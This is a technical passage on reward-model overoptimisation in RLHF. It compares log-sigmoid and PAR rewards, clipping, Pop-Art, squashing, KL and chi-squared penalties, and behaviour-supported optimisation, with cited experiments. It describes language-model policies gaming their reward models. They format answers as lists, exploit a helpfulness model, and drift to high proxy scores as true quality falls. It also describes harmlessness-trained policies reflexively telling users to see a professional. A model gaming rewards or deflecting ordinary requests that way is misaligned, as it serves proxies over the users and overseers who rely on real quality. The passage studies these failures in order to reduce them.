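The choice of reference decides where the reward levels off. A reference that is too weak makes the policy stop improving early, while one that is too strong leaves every response on the straight part of the log-sigmoid, where the transform has no effect. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, where no stock reply is a sensible standard, they used the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores on each prompt. To estimate it, they sampled 64 responses per prompt, trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation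 of the scores, and assumed a normal distribution, which puts the 85th percentile about one standard deviation above the mean.

PAR uses responses drawn from the reference policy, ten per prompt by default, and averages the resulting probabilities:

u = (1/M)·[σ(r − r_ref,1) + … + σ(r − r_ref,M)].

PAR estimates the chance that a response beats a random response from the reference policy. It does this by averaging the chances of beating each sampled reference, not by averaging the reference scores first. Suppose two references score 0 and 6, and the policy's response also scores 6. Its chance of beating the first is almost 1 and its chance of beating the second is 0.5, so PAR gives it a reward of about 0.75. Comparing it with the average reference score of 3 would give about 0.95, which leaves much less reward to gain from beating the stronger reference.

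More references make the estimate less noisy but do not change its expected value. That may be why Fu and colleagues saw similar training curves with one to ten references. Using a single reference requires generating and scoring one extra response per prompt.

### What the log-sigmoid did in training

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's public preference data, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a reward model of 220 million parameters on half of each set and used prompts from the other half to fine-tune a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They ran PPO for 20,000 steps at each of several KL penalties, with the raw reward and with the transformed one. To judge the responses, they used a much larger reward model trained on the same preferences and a medium-sized PaLM 2 model that compared responses directly.

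A response counted as a win under the larger reward model only if it beat the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The PaLM 2 judge compared each response with a random one from the starting model. The transformed reward gave higher win rates under both judges at every KL distance. Because the comparison holds KL distance fixed, an effect similar to early stopping would not explain the higher win rates. The transformed runs needed a weaker KL penalty to reach the same distance, because a policy with little reward left to gain stops moving away from the starting model.

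At matched divergence, the transformed reward also led to fewer very low and very high proxy rewards. The policy's limited divergence had gone toward improving weak responses instead of pushing strong ones further. Two known shortcuts also became less common. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness reward tended to format answers as lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness reward often told users to consult a therapist, doctor or other professional.

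The evidence is limited because neither judge was human, and the larger reward model was trained on the same labels as the one used for fine-tuning, so it would share any systematic error in them. But the PaLM 2 judge was not trained on those labels in the same way, and its judgments showed an effect in the same direction.

### Adding up several goals

Developers often want a response to be good in several respects, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They usually add the scores from separate reward models, perhaps with weights. A very high score on one goal can then make up for failure on another.

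Because logarithms turn products into sums, adding log-sigmoid rewards gives

log σ(z₁) + log σ(z₂) = log[σ(z₁)·σ(z₂)].

If the two judgments are independent for a given prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good on both counts, so the sum acts like a logical "and".

Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two goals with one that has a 45% chance on the first goal and 99% on the second. The raw centred scores are 2.20 + 2.20 for the balanced response and −0.20 + 4.60 for the lopsided one, so the raw reward rates them about equally, at 4.4. The probabilities of meeting both goals are 0.81 and 0.45, and with β = 1 the transformed reward favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

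Adding two PAR rewards gives the expected number of goals met, so a response with a 99% chance of meeting one goal and a 1% chance of meeting the other earns the same total as one with a 50% chance of meeting each. The log-sigmoid sum favours the second response because its chance of meeting both goals is 0.25, about 25 times the first response's 0.0099.

The independence assumption can fail, for example when the same factual mistake would make an answer both unhelpful and harmful. The two judgments then tend to agree, and multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that the answer is both helpful and harmless. Separate reward models can't show how the judgments are related, so some assumption about this is unavoidable.

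In the experiments, a response won if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. For the baseline, Wang and colleagues tried nine weightings of the raw scores and kept the best. The transformed sum needs no weights, but its reference levels also affect the balance between the goals. Lowering the reference for one goal makes its reward level off sooner, so the other goal has more influence on the sum. They set both references at the median for best-of-n sampling and raised the one for helpfulness to the 75th percentile for PPO, a choice guided by the baseline's best weights.

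The transformed sum outperformed the raw sum with both best-of-n sampling and PPO. Best-of-n used at most 191 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 4.3 nats, and there was little reward hacking at that divergence. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the gain there mainly to the logical "and". The advantage was much larger at high divergence under PPO, where the raw sum led to reward hacking. The raw sum encouraged very high harmlessness scores, and the policy then exploited the helpfulness model to recover the helpfulness score it had lost.

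### Finding the ceiling from data

A percentile of the reference policy's scores is a guess at where high scores stop being informative. With some measure of true quality, one can look for that point directly. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call it the proxy point, the proxy reward beyond which further increases are associated with lower quality.

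One study fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, older language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, which measures the overlap in wording with a human reply, and the other measured whether the response had the same intent as that reply, such as asking a question. An average of other text metrics, covering lexical quality and diversity, served as a proxy for true quality. When PPO maximised either reward alone without a KL penalty, quality rose and then fell. METEOR can only take values from 0 to 1, but quality began to fall while the average METEOR score was still below 0.25, so bounding a reward doesn't prevent this decline if the bound is far above the range where higher scores improve quality.

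The two rewards interact, so the best level for one depends on the other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards and used its highest point to set a target for each. These targets differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately, and policies trained to the joint targets did better.

To keep training at these targets, they used constrained optimisation. Their most successful version, ξ-PPO, searches for the policy closest to the reference policy whose average rewards equal the targets. It gives each reward a weight that it adjusts during training. The weight on METEOR, for example, rises when the average score is below its target and can become negative when the score is above it. A negative weight rewards the policy for lowering the score.

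Reward clipping removes the incentive to score higher but, unlike the constraint, does not reverse it. Clipping also applies to each response, while the constraint applies to the average. A policy could meet an average target of 5 by scoring 0 on half its responses and 10 on the other half, but a clip at 5 would count each 10 as a 5.

Moskovitz and colleagues compared ξ-PPO with four alternatives:

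- μ-PPO, which requires each average to be at least its target, came close but let the intent score drift past its proxy point.
- All-PPO, which maximises the rewards subject to upper limits, did worse, probably because its optimisation was unstable.
- PPO-SAT, which penalises the squared distance of each reward from its target but keeps the weights fixed, did worse too.
- Ordinary PPO, whose fixed weights they tuned over ten runs, as many as they used to locate the proxy points, also did worse than ξ-PPO and was less stable when they trained both for three times as long.

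Setting the targets 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but level off lower, while setting them 10% too high brought back overoptimisation. To avoid the ten preliminary runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also let a search algorithm adjust the targets during a single run of twice the usual length. This gave strong results, though the range of sensible targets was small enough that the search might have started near a good one.

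All of these versions need some measurements of true quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a reward model built on a language model and uses a gold model to locate the proxy point. It repeats the procedure several times and keeps the most conservative value. Judging by the 10% experiment, that choice guards against overoptimisation but sacrifices some quality. A proxy point is also specific to one reward model and training set-up, so anyone who replaces the reward model has to find the point again.

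### Where the probabilities stop being reliable

The sigmoid needs no such measurements, but it relies on the reward model's probabilities being right. A model is calibrated if people agree with it about 90% of the time on pairs where it assigns a 90% preference, and likewise for other percentages. Without calibration, the steepness of σ(r − r_ref) has no special justification. Fu and colleagues treat the best rate of saturation as an open question.

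Training can make a reward model poorly calibrated. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how Bradley–Terry training can drive preference probabilities towards 1, and proposes a training objective with a penalty that limits the growth of score gaps. If a model's gaps are all twice as large as they should be, then at a centred reward of 3 it predicts a 95% preference when the correct figure is 82%. PAR therefore levels off too early and discards real differences in quality. Dividing the scores by 2 corrects this error, and the factor can be estimated from comparisons held out of training.

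Accuracy is an imperfect guide to whether a model needs this repair. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of models from RewardBench2, a public test in which a reward model picks the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but the correlation was not strong enough to rule out a model doing well on one measure and poorly on the other.

Rescaling can't correct errors that depend on the kind of response. Fu and colleagues compared PAR's preference probabilities during training with win rates judged by DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. The two agreed at first, but less closely once the predicted preference passed about 0.8. They take this as support for bounding the reward, and bounded rewards did keep the two closer together. But a preference of 0.8 corresponds to a centred reward of only 1.4, where PAR's slope is 0.16, almost two-thirds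 of its maximum. Two-fifths of the reward that a policy can gain by moving from a tie with the reference to certain victory lies above 0.8. The evidence therefore supports limiting the reward, but suggests that the limit should take effect at lower scores than it does with the sigmoid.

Policy training can expose such errors even in a reward model that passed a calibration test. A test on the reference policy's responses contains few with the highest scores, because that policy rarely produces them. At the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, responses to a prompt that have equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so if the scores were calibrated at that level for that prompt, they stay calibrated. But a real optimiser adjusts parameters that many responses share, so it can arrive at responses unlike any in the test.

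When the reward model ranks high-scoring responses wrongly, a saturating reward limits the damage but doesn't correct the ranking. Suppose the reward model scores a response six points above the reference when it should score it below. PAR gives this response 0.9975, and gives 0.95 to a good response scored three points above the reference. The bad response still ranks higher, but its lead is 0.045, compared with 3 under the raw reward.

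## The case against clipping: it changes what is being optimised

Clipping steadies training by altering some of the rewards, which may change what the agent learns to do. Hado van Hasselt and colleagues make this objection in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. If every reward in a game is positive and at least as large as the limit, clipping makes them all equal. The agent then maximises how often it scores instead of how many points it scores.

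Their main example is Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze and can sometimes catch ghosts. A dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100, according to *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and a ghost can be worth up to 1,600. DQN clips all three rewards to 1. Suppose the agent has time either to eat five dots or to catch a 1,600-point ghost. The ghost is worth 32 times as many points, but the clipped rewards favour the dots by 5 to 1. In the experiments, the agent with clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts and averaged 2,711 points. An agent that learned from the raw rewards, with Pop-Art to keep training stable, hunted ghosts and averaged 4,964.

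*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) gives a similar example from Bowling, where a strike earns the same clipped reward as knocking down a single pin.

### A choice that clipping reverses

The objection also applies outside video games. Suppose a language model can give a safe, generic answer (A) that always scores 1, or an ambitious answer (B) that scores 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. B is better on average, by 3 to 1. Clipping rewards at 1 lowers B's average to 0.3, so A now has the higher average. The same happens with any ceiling c below about 3.3, because B's average is then 0.3c.

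The reversal is a mistake if the score of 10 is accurate, because clipping then makes the policy give up two-thirds of the available reward. If the reward model is wrong and the response is worthless, A is the better option and clipping leads the policy to it. Clipping has the same effect in both cases because it uses only the score, which is 10 either way.

### How Pop-Art rescales without changing the goal

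Pop-Art stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It leaves the rewards alone and normalises each target Y that the network learns to predict. The last layer of the network computes a normalised prediction n = w·h + b, where h is the output of the layers below, and the actual prediction is σn + μ. Each new target leads to three steps:

1. Update the running averages of the target and its square, μ′ = (1−β)μ + βY and ν′ = (1−β)ν + βY², and set the new scale to σ′ = √(ν′ − μ′²).
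2. Rewrite the last layer so that all the actual predictions stay the same: w′ = (σ/σ′)·w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.
3. Train the network towards the normalised target, (Y − μ′)/σ′.

For example, if the running mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a target of 110 is 50 standard deviations above the mean. With β = 0.1, the first step raises the mean to 20 and the standard deviation to about 30, so the network trains on a normalised target of 2.99. If the network predicted 13 for a screen, the second step changes its normalised prediction from 1.5 to −0.23, which still converts back to 13 under the new mean and standard deviation.

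Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the absolute value of a normalised target cannot exceed √((1−β)/β), whatever the rewards are. The limit is 3 for β = 0.1 and about 100 for β = 0.0001, which they used on Atari. With β = 1/n, the limit is √(n−1), the same as for a batch of n normalised rewards. In both cases, the limit exists because the new value enters the statistics before the network learns from it. But Pop-Art only shifts and stretches the scale on which the network predicts, so B stays ahead of A.

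They tested whether the second step was needed on a small network that learned to output integers up to 1,023, with the number 65,535 appearing once every 1,000 examples. Without normalisation, the learning rate had to be so low that the network hardly improved between the large targets. Rescaling without the second step allowed faster learning, but each large target disrupted the predictions for the small ones. Pop-Art did much better than either method.

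### Mixed results on Atari

Pop-Art evened out gradient sizes across the 57 games better than clipping did, but the scores were less one-sided:

| Game | Clipped rewards | Raw rewards with Pop-Art | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 | 2,413 |
| Bowling | 68 | 102 | 161 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Skiing | −9,022 | −13,585 | −4,337 |
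| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 | 17,668 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, the median difference was 0.4 percentage points in Pop-Art's favour and the mean difference was 34, so a few large gains account for most of the mean difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward clipping, because the original agent clipped both rewards and prediction errors and the Pop-Art agent clipped neither.

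In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a valuable mothership quickly, which moved it on to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this result to the discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents consider only the next dozen or so seconds. Clipping misrepresented the mothership's value but happened to compensate for the short horizon.

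Skiing is more surprising because Schaul and colleagues list it with Bowling as a game that clipping can make impossible to solve. They point out that the game gives large negative rewards at every step, while a new network predicts values near zero and can take hundreds of millions of frames to correct them. In preliminary runs where they started the predictions near the average return, the agent passed human level within two billion frames. Raw rewards alone are therefore not enough in Skiing, though they may be necessary.

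The case for Pop-Art is stronger when one agent has to learn many games at once. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues trained a single network on all 57 games in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), with separate normalisation statistics for each game. With clipped rewards, the Pop-Art agent's median score was 110% of human performance, compared with about 60% for the same agent without Pop-Art. With raw rewards, the ordinary agent fell to 0.3% and learned nothing in at least half the games, while the Pop-Art agent scored 101% according to the paper's text, or 107% according to its results table. A control agent with the same extra outputs but no normalisation did slightly worse than the ordinary one, so the gain did not come from the larger network.

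Clipping did better in later comparisons. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) replaced several Atari-specific tricks with adaptive methods, one at a time. Reward clipping was the only trick that kept a significant overall advantage over its replacement, Pop-Art, although Pop-Art did much better in games such as Centipede. They suggest that counting rewards is a good strategy in many Atari games and may also help an agent explore. Schaul and colleagues likewise found that clipping gave a higher mean score than the other scaling methods they tried.

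The 2019 study also tested its agents, without retuning, on 28 simulated control tasks, where the fully adaptive agent did much better than the one with all the Atari tricks. This result is little evidence for or against clipping, because the rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so a limit of ±1 never changes them.

Pop-Art can also be unstable when a reward is extreme. The score counter in Asterix resets when it reaches a million, which gives the agent a single reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues saw Pop-Art's scale jump in response, and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Clipping would have changed this reward to −1.

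### Squashing the values

A compromise is to compress large values without making them equal. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, train the network to predict a squashed version of the future score, using

h(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z|+1) − 1) + εz,

where ε is a small positive number. Ignoring the ε term, 10 becomes 2.3 and 1,600 becomes 39, so a ghost that was worth 160 dots is now worth about 17. To form a target, the learner converts its prediction for the next screen back to the original scale, adds the reward, and squashes the total:

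target = h(r + γ·h⁻¹(next prediction)).

The raw reward goes into the sum, so the order of outcomes stays the same. But when outcomes are random, the network learns the average squashed score, which differs from the squashed average. In the earlier example, A gets 0.41 and B gets 0.3 × 2.32 = 0.70, so B still wins. If B succeeded only 15% of the time, it would win by 1.5 to 1 on the raw scale but lose by 0.35 to 0.41 after squashing. B needs a success rate above 10% to win with raw rewards and above about 18% with squashed values. With rewards clipped at 1, it can never win. Squashing thus also favours safe options over risky ones, though much less than a tight clip does.

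The transform's convergence guarantee applies only if the discount factor γ is below 1 divided by the product of the steepest slopes of h and its inverse. For this h, the bound is ε/(0.5 + ε). Using γ = 0.99 would require an ε of about 50, which would make h almost a straight line, so only experiments support using small values of ε. According to Dann and Thangarajah, Pohlen and colleagues found that squashing worked significantly better than Pop-Art on Atari, and it became the dominant way of handling raw Atari rewards. *Agent57* (2020), an agent designed to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games, uses it.

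Dann and Thangarajah then built a game that is hard for both methods. It starts as Pong, with rewards of ±1, and switches after the agent scores 10 points to Atlantis, where rewards are about a thousand times larger. The Pop-Art agent made no meaningful progress beyond Pong, probably because the first large rewards raised the scale so much that the small ones hardly affected training any more. An outlier shrinks the other rewards in a batch in much the same way. Squashing got somewhat further, but both methods failed in a version of Pong where the reward doubled with each point the agent scored.

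Their own solution bounds what the network learns from without discarding the size of the reward. It splits each reward into bounded parts. For example, a reward of 6.5 fills a bucket of size 1, a bucket of size 2 and 87.5% of a bucket of size 4, which gives the parts 1, 1 and 0.875. The network learns to predict each part separately, and adding up the predictions, weighted by bucket size, recovers the full value. This agent made considerable progress in both of their difficult games. On six ordinary Atari games, it comfortably beat both rival methods in three and lost to one of them in another.

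### Three costs for language models

In fine-tuning, a response usually gets one score, so clipping at a ceiling rewards the policy for reaching the ceiling reliably and ignores how far above it a response lands. The first problem is that responses above the ceiling become tied. If four responses to a prompt score 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the ceiling is 2, they all earn 2, so their scores give GRPO no learning signal and only the KL penalty still acts on the policy. With the same ceiling, if the scores are 1, 3, 5 and 9, the last three responses all get an advantage of 0.58, so the update does not favour the 9 over the 3 or the 5.

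Whole groups tie more often as the share of a prompt's responses above the ceiling grows. If the share is 50%, a group of eight independent responses ties at the ceiling 0.4% of the time. At 90% the figure is 43%, and at 99% it is about 92%. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem for rewards that only mark answers as right or wrong, and warns that loss and accuracy curves can look normal while it happens. A tie among correct answers under such rewards usually means that the policy has mastered the prompt, whereas responses tied at a clipped score may still differ in quality. PAR avoids exact ties because its curve never becomes flat.

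Comparing rewards with a fixed value instead of the group mean restores a gradient. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every incorrect one −1, and proves that learning from groups with no correct answer raises the chance of finding one. This helps less with responses tied at a ceiling, because they would all get the same advantage and the differences between them would still be missing. A critic in PPO has a similar effect until it learns to predict the ceiling and the advantages vanish.

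A ceiling chosen at the start can also become outdated. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues found that the mean and spread of returns in some Atari games changed by several orders of magnitude as the agent improved. Proxy rewards tend to rise during fine-tuning too, though less dramatically. Suppose they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the ceiling is 3. When the mean is 0, the ceiling affects about one response in 740. It affects half of them when the mean reaches 3 and 84% when it reaches 4, so a setting meant for rare outliers becomes the main influence on what the policy learns.

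PPO-max sets the ceiling from the recent mean and standard deviation of the scores, which keeps clipping rare. But the ceiling then rises with the scores, so it no longer stops the policy from pursuing ever higher proxy rewards. A fixed ceiling does stop this, but more and more responses tie at the ceiling.

The third problem arises when developers clip several rewards and add them up. Suppose one response scores 6 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and another scores 2 on both. The raw totals are 7 and 4. With each reward clipped at 2, they become 3 and 4, so the second response wins. Developers may want this, since it stops one very high score from making up for a weakness elsewhere. But the limits also act as hidden weights. Once a response is above the helpfulness limit, the policy can give up helpfulness for even a tiny gain in harmlessness, as long as helpfulness stays above the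 limit. The same limit will also affect two reward models very differently if one's scores are typically ten times as spread out as the other's.

Clipping also does not make the goals equally influential. In the multi-task experiments, games with more frequent rewards could still dominate training after clipping, which is why each game had its own normalisation statistics. Normalising each reward model's scores separately would likewise give the models similar influence on the policy. But equal influence is also a choice of weights, and developers may have good reasons to want harmlessness to count for more.

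### A game score is the goal, and a proxy reward is an estimate

The Atari evidence for all three drawbacks is limited because researchers judge an Atari agent by the game's score, so a 1,600-point ghost is worth 1,600 points by definition. In Atari, any change to the rewards therefore moves the training objective away from the true one, even if it sometimes makes learning easier. A reward model's score is only an estimate of quality, so removing the clip makes the policy follow that estimate more closely, including its errors. Pop-Art would not correct these errors, since it preserves the order of the options even when the reward model has ranked them wrongly.

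In the two-option example, suppose a response that scores 10 is really worth 10 with probability q and is worthless otherwise, while A's score of 1 is accurate. B's true average is then 0.3 × 10q = 3q, so B is the better option only if q is above one third. Training on raw rewards leads the policy to B whatever q is, and clipping at 1 always leads it to A. A ceiling of 10q would give the right choice in every case, because it replaces the score with what such a response is worth on average. But setting that ceiling requires knowing how often the reward model's highest scores are right.

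## The case for limiting the policy instead of the reward

Many researchers avoid choosing a ceiling for the scores by limiting the policy instead. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, so they try to keep such responses common in the policy's output.

### The KL penalty in practice

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference policy, but a high enough reward can outweigh it. With β = 0.02, one extra point of proxy reward offsets 50 nats of divergence. The penalty also adds up over tokens. If every token of a 200-token response is 10% more likely than under the reference policy, the total is 19 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.38 points. The penalty for a 20-token response with the same shift is a tenth of that.

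Developers usually find β by trial. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that human ratings were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) used 0.02 for most runs and describes the value as chosen "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a divergence that seemed reasonable.

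The best value of β also depends on the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), overall performance dropped sharply at small β with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but much less with a 70-billion-parameter one. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 suffered less from a small β, probably because GPT-4 judges that benchmark and the reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences. A weak penalty can therefore look safe on a benchmark whose judge shares the reward model's errors.

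Even a fixed β does not fix the distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they chose a target divergence instead and let a controller adjust β. It computes the relative error

e = clip((KL − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

and multiplies β by 1 + K·e, where K is a small constant. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the error of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and with K = 0.1 the coefficient rises by 2%. It keeps rising at each update until the divergence comes back down. The clip stops one noisy KL estimate from changing β abruptly. This turns the price into an approximate budget, but someone still has to choose the budget.

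### Stopping early

A simpler way to enforce a divergence budget is to stop training when the policy reaches it. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty does not improve true quality at a given divergence. If this holds generally, little is lost by stopping training instead of using the penalty.

Developers can stop training after a set number of steps, at a chosen divergence, or when measured quality starts to fall. Only the last rule responds directly to overoptimisation, and it requires fresh human judgments or a trusted substitute during training. The proxy reward is a poor guide to when to stop. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Juntao Dai and colleagues tested the constrained method of Moskovitz and colleagues, which holds the average proxy reward near a threshold, and found that the gold score kept changing while the proxy reward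 stayed there. Stopping also ends training on every prompt at once, including those on which the policy is still improving.

### A steeper price for rare responses

Some researchers argue that KL is the wrong measure of distance. Where KL averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, the χ² divergence (chi-squared) averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − 1.

The difference is large when the policy makes a very rare response fairly common. The two changes below have the same KL divergence:

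| Change to the policy | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| A group of responses goes from 50% to 70% of the output | 0.082 | 0.16 |
| A one-in-a-million response goes to 1% of the output | 0.082 | 100 |

In the second case the ratio is 10,000. Its logarithm is only 9.2, and the response makes up only 1% of the output, so the change barely increases the KL divergence. Yet the reward model's training data probably doesn't include this response, even if it contains 100,000 comparisons of the reference policy's responses.

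The two penalties also lead to different optimal policies. Under a χ² penalty with coefficient β, the best policy satisfies

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = max(0, (r(x,y) − λ)/(2β)),

where λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for the prompt sum to one. The ratio grows in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. With β = 1, ten extra points multiply a response's odds by 22,000 under KL, while under χ² they add 5 to its ratio.

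*Correlated Proxies* (2024) supports χ² with a lower bound on the true reward. Let c be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the behaviour of the starting policy, and measure both gains over that policy in its own standard deviations. If c is positive, then for any new policy

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − c²)·χ²)] / c.

We can derive the bound by rescaling both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy. The proxy is then c times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − c²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √(1 − c²) · √χ². Subtracting this worst case from the proxy gain and dividing by c gives the bound.

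With c = 0.8, χ² = 4 and a proxy gain of 1.5, the true gain is at least 0.375. If c is 0.5 instead, the bound is −0.46, so the policy may have become worse. The theorem requires finite variances but assumes nothing about the proxy's accuracy away from the starting policy. Limiting KL gives no such bound from the variance alone, which matters if reward errors are heavy-tailed.

However, the same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ², so the bound is positive only if the policy gets more than √(1 − c²) of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance. The required share is 60% for c = 0.8 and 87% for c = 0.5. Developers also need some measurements of true quality to estimate c.

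*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) shows that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overfitting to a fixed set of preferences, and adds χ² regularisation to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO defines the policy's implicit reward as β·log(π/π_ref). The paper's method, χPO, uses β·[π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)] instead, which requires changing one line of code.

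χPO's guarantee depends on single-policy concentrability, a measure of how well the data cover the responses of one comparison policy. The better the coverage, the less data χPO needs to do nearly as well as that policy. The data need not cover every policy that training might reach, but if they hardly cover an excellent policy, the guarantee gives little assurance that χPO will match it. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards, and that the language model can represent the regularised optimum.

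The sensitivity that makes χ² protective also makes it hard to measure during reinforcement learning. In the second row of the table, 53% of batches of 64 responses don't contain the rare response, and these give an estimated χ² of about zero. If the rare response appears once, the estimate is 156.

### Staying inside the reward model's data

Distance from the reference policy is an indirect measure of distance from the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues try to detect the boundary of those data directly. They also train the reward model to predict the next token in the responses it learned from, and they call a token "supported" if its predicted probability is above zero. Since a language model's softmax output is never exactly zero, anyone implementing the method has to choose a small cut-off instead.

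To test this signal, they collected responses from their training runs and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of the pairs of supported responses, but on only 58.1% of the pairs with unsupported tokens, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

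Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), leaves the reward model's scores alone and changes what the critic learns. Let Q(s,a) be the predicted future reward after adding token a to text s. The training target is

- r(s,a) + γ·(average Q of the next token), if a is supported;
- Q_min, the lowest possible value, if a is not.

The critic therefore learns to expect a poor outcome after an unsupported token, and PPO makes that token less likely even if the finished response would score well. Dai and colleagues prove that these targets determine a unique set of values. If a policy uses only supported tokens, those tokens keep their ordinary values, and the policy improves until it has the highest expected proxy reward of any supported policy. The proof assumes exact values and full optimisation in every round, and any errors in the proxy reward inside the supported region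 remain.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, trained on 57,000 preference pairs, to relabel 30,000 examples for three proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an early open model. The experiments compared BSPO with PPO (with and without a KL penalty), the constrained method, and two ways of combining four reward models. BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three proxies, and its gold score kept rising along with its proxy reward, while most of the other methods overoptimised.

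BSPO also avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences than those at which the KL-penalised runs failed. This is good evidence that a large divergence is not harmful in itself. But a gold model is more consistent than human labellers, and new prompts may have no supported responses, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

### What ratio clipping does and does not limit

PPO's ratio clipping limits the size of each update, but not the total distance from the reference policy. A token whose probability rises by up to 20% at each update can go from 0.1% to 90% in 38 updates.

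Whether a token still contributes a gradient depends on both its advantage and its ratio:

| | Ratio below 1−ε | Ratio within the range | Ratio above 1+ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Gradient remains | Gradient remains | Gradient is zero |
| Negative advantage | Gradient is zero | Gradient remains | Gradient remains |

The gradient vanishes only when the probability has moved past the limit in the direction that the advantage favours. Nothing then pulls the probability back, and updates for other tokens can push it further because tokens share parameters. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect unless the optimiser takes more than one step on the same batch.

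*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines policy clipping with rewards that contain no information. Earlier work had found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics when a coin flip decides the reward, and attributed this to clipping. A 20% limit on the relative change in a token's probability lets a token at 50% gain ten percentage points but a token at 1% gain only 0.2, so clipping might strengthen whatever the model already prefers.

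Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards with and without the clip, using groups of 16 responses and no KL penalty. The clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary update term was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Test scores often improved without the clip and sometimes fell with it, so clipping does not explain the gains.

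The variety of the responses shrank steadily with clipping and grew without it. Clipping also prevented some failures. Another model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, went from 65.6% to 76.6% on the test within 100 steps of unclipped training, but its gradients exploded around step 150. Clipping therefore seems to stabilize training but not to guide it in a useful direction by itself. Random rewards isolate that effect well, but they cannot show how clipping interacts with a reward model's systematic errors.

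### Replacing the clip with a penalty

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, object to the flat regions in the table. They replace PPO's clipped term with

ρ·A − |A|·(ρ − 1)²/(2ε),

where ρ is the probability ratio and A the advantage. The expression is largest at ρ = 1 + ε for a positive advantage and at 1 − ε for a negative one. With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, its slope falls from 1 at a ratio of 1 to zero at 1.2 and −0.5 at 1.3, so a token that overshoots gets pulled back.

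They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B against a learned reward model with standard settings, changing only this term:

| Measure | Before | With clipping | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, % | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length, % | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| Arena-Hard score | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general tests | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.577 |

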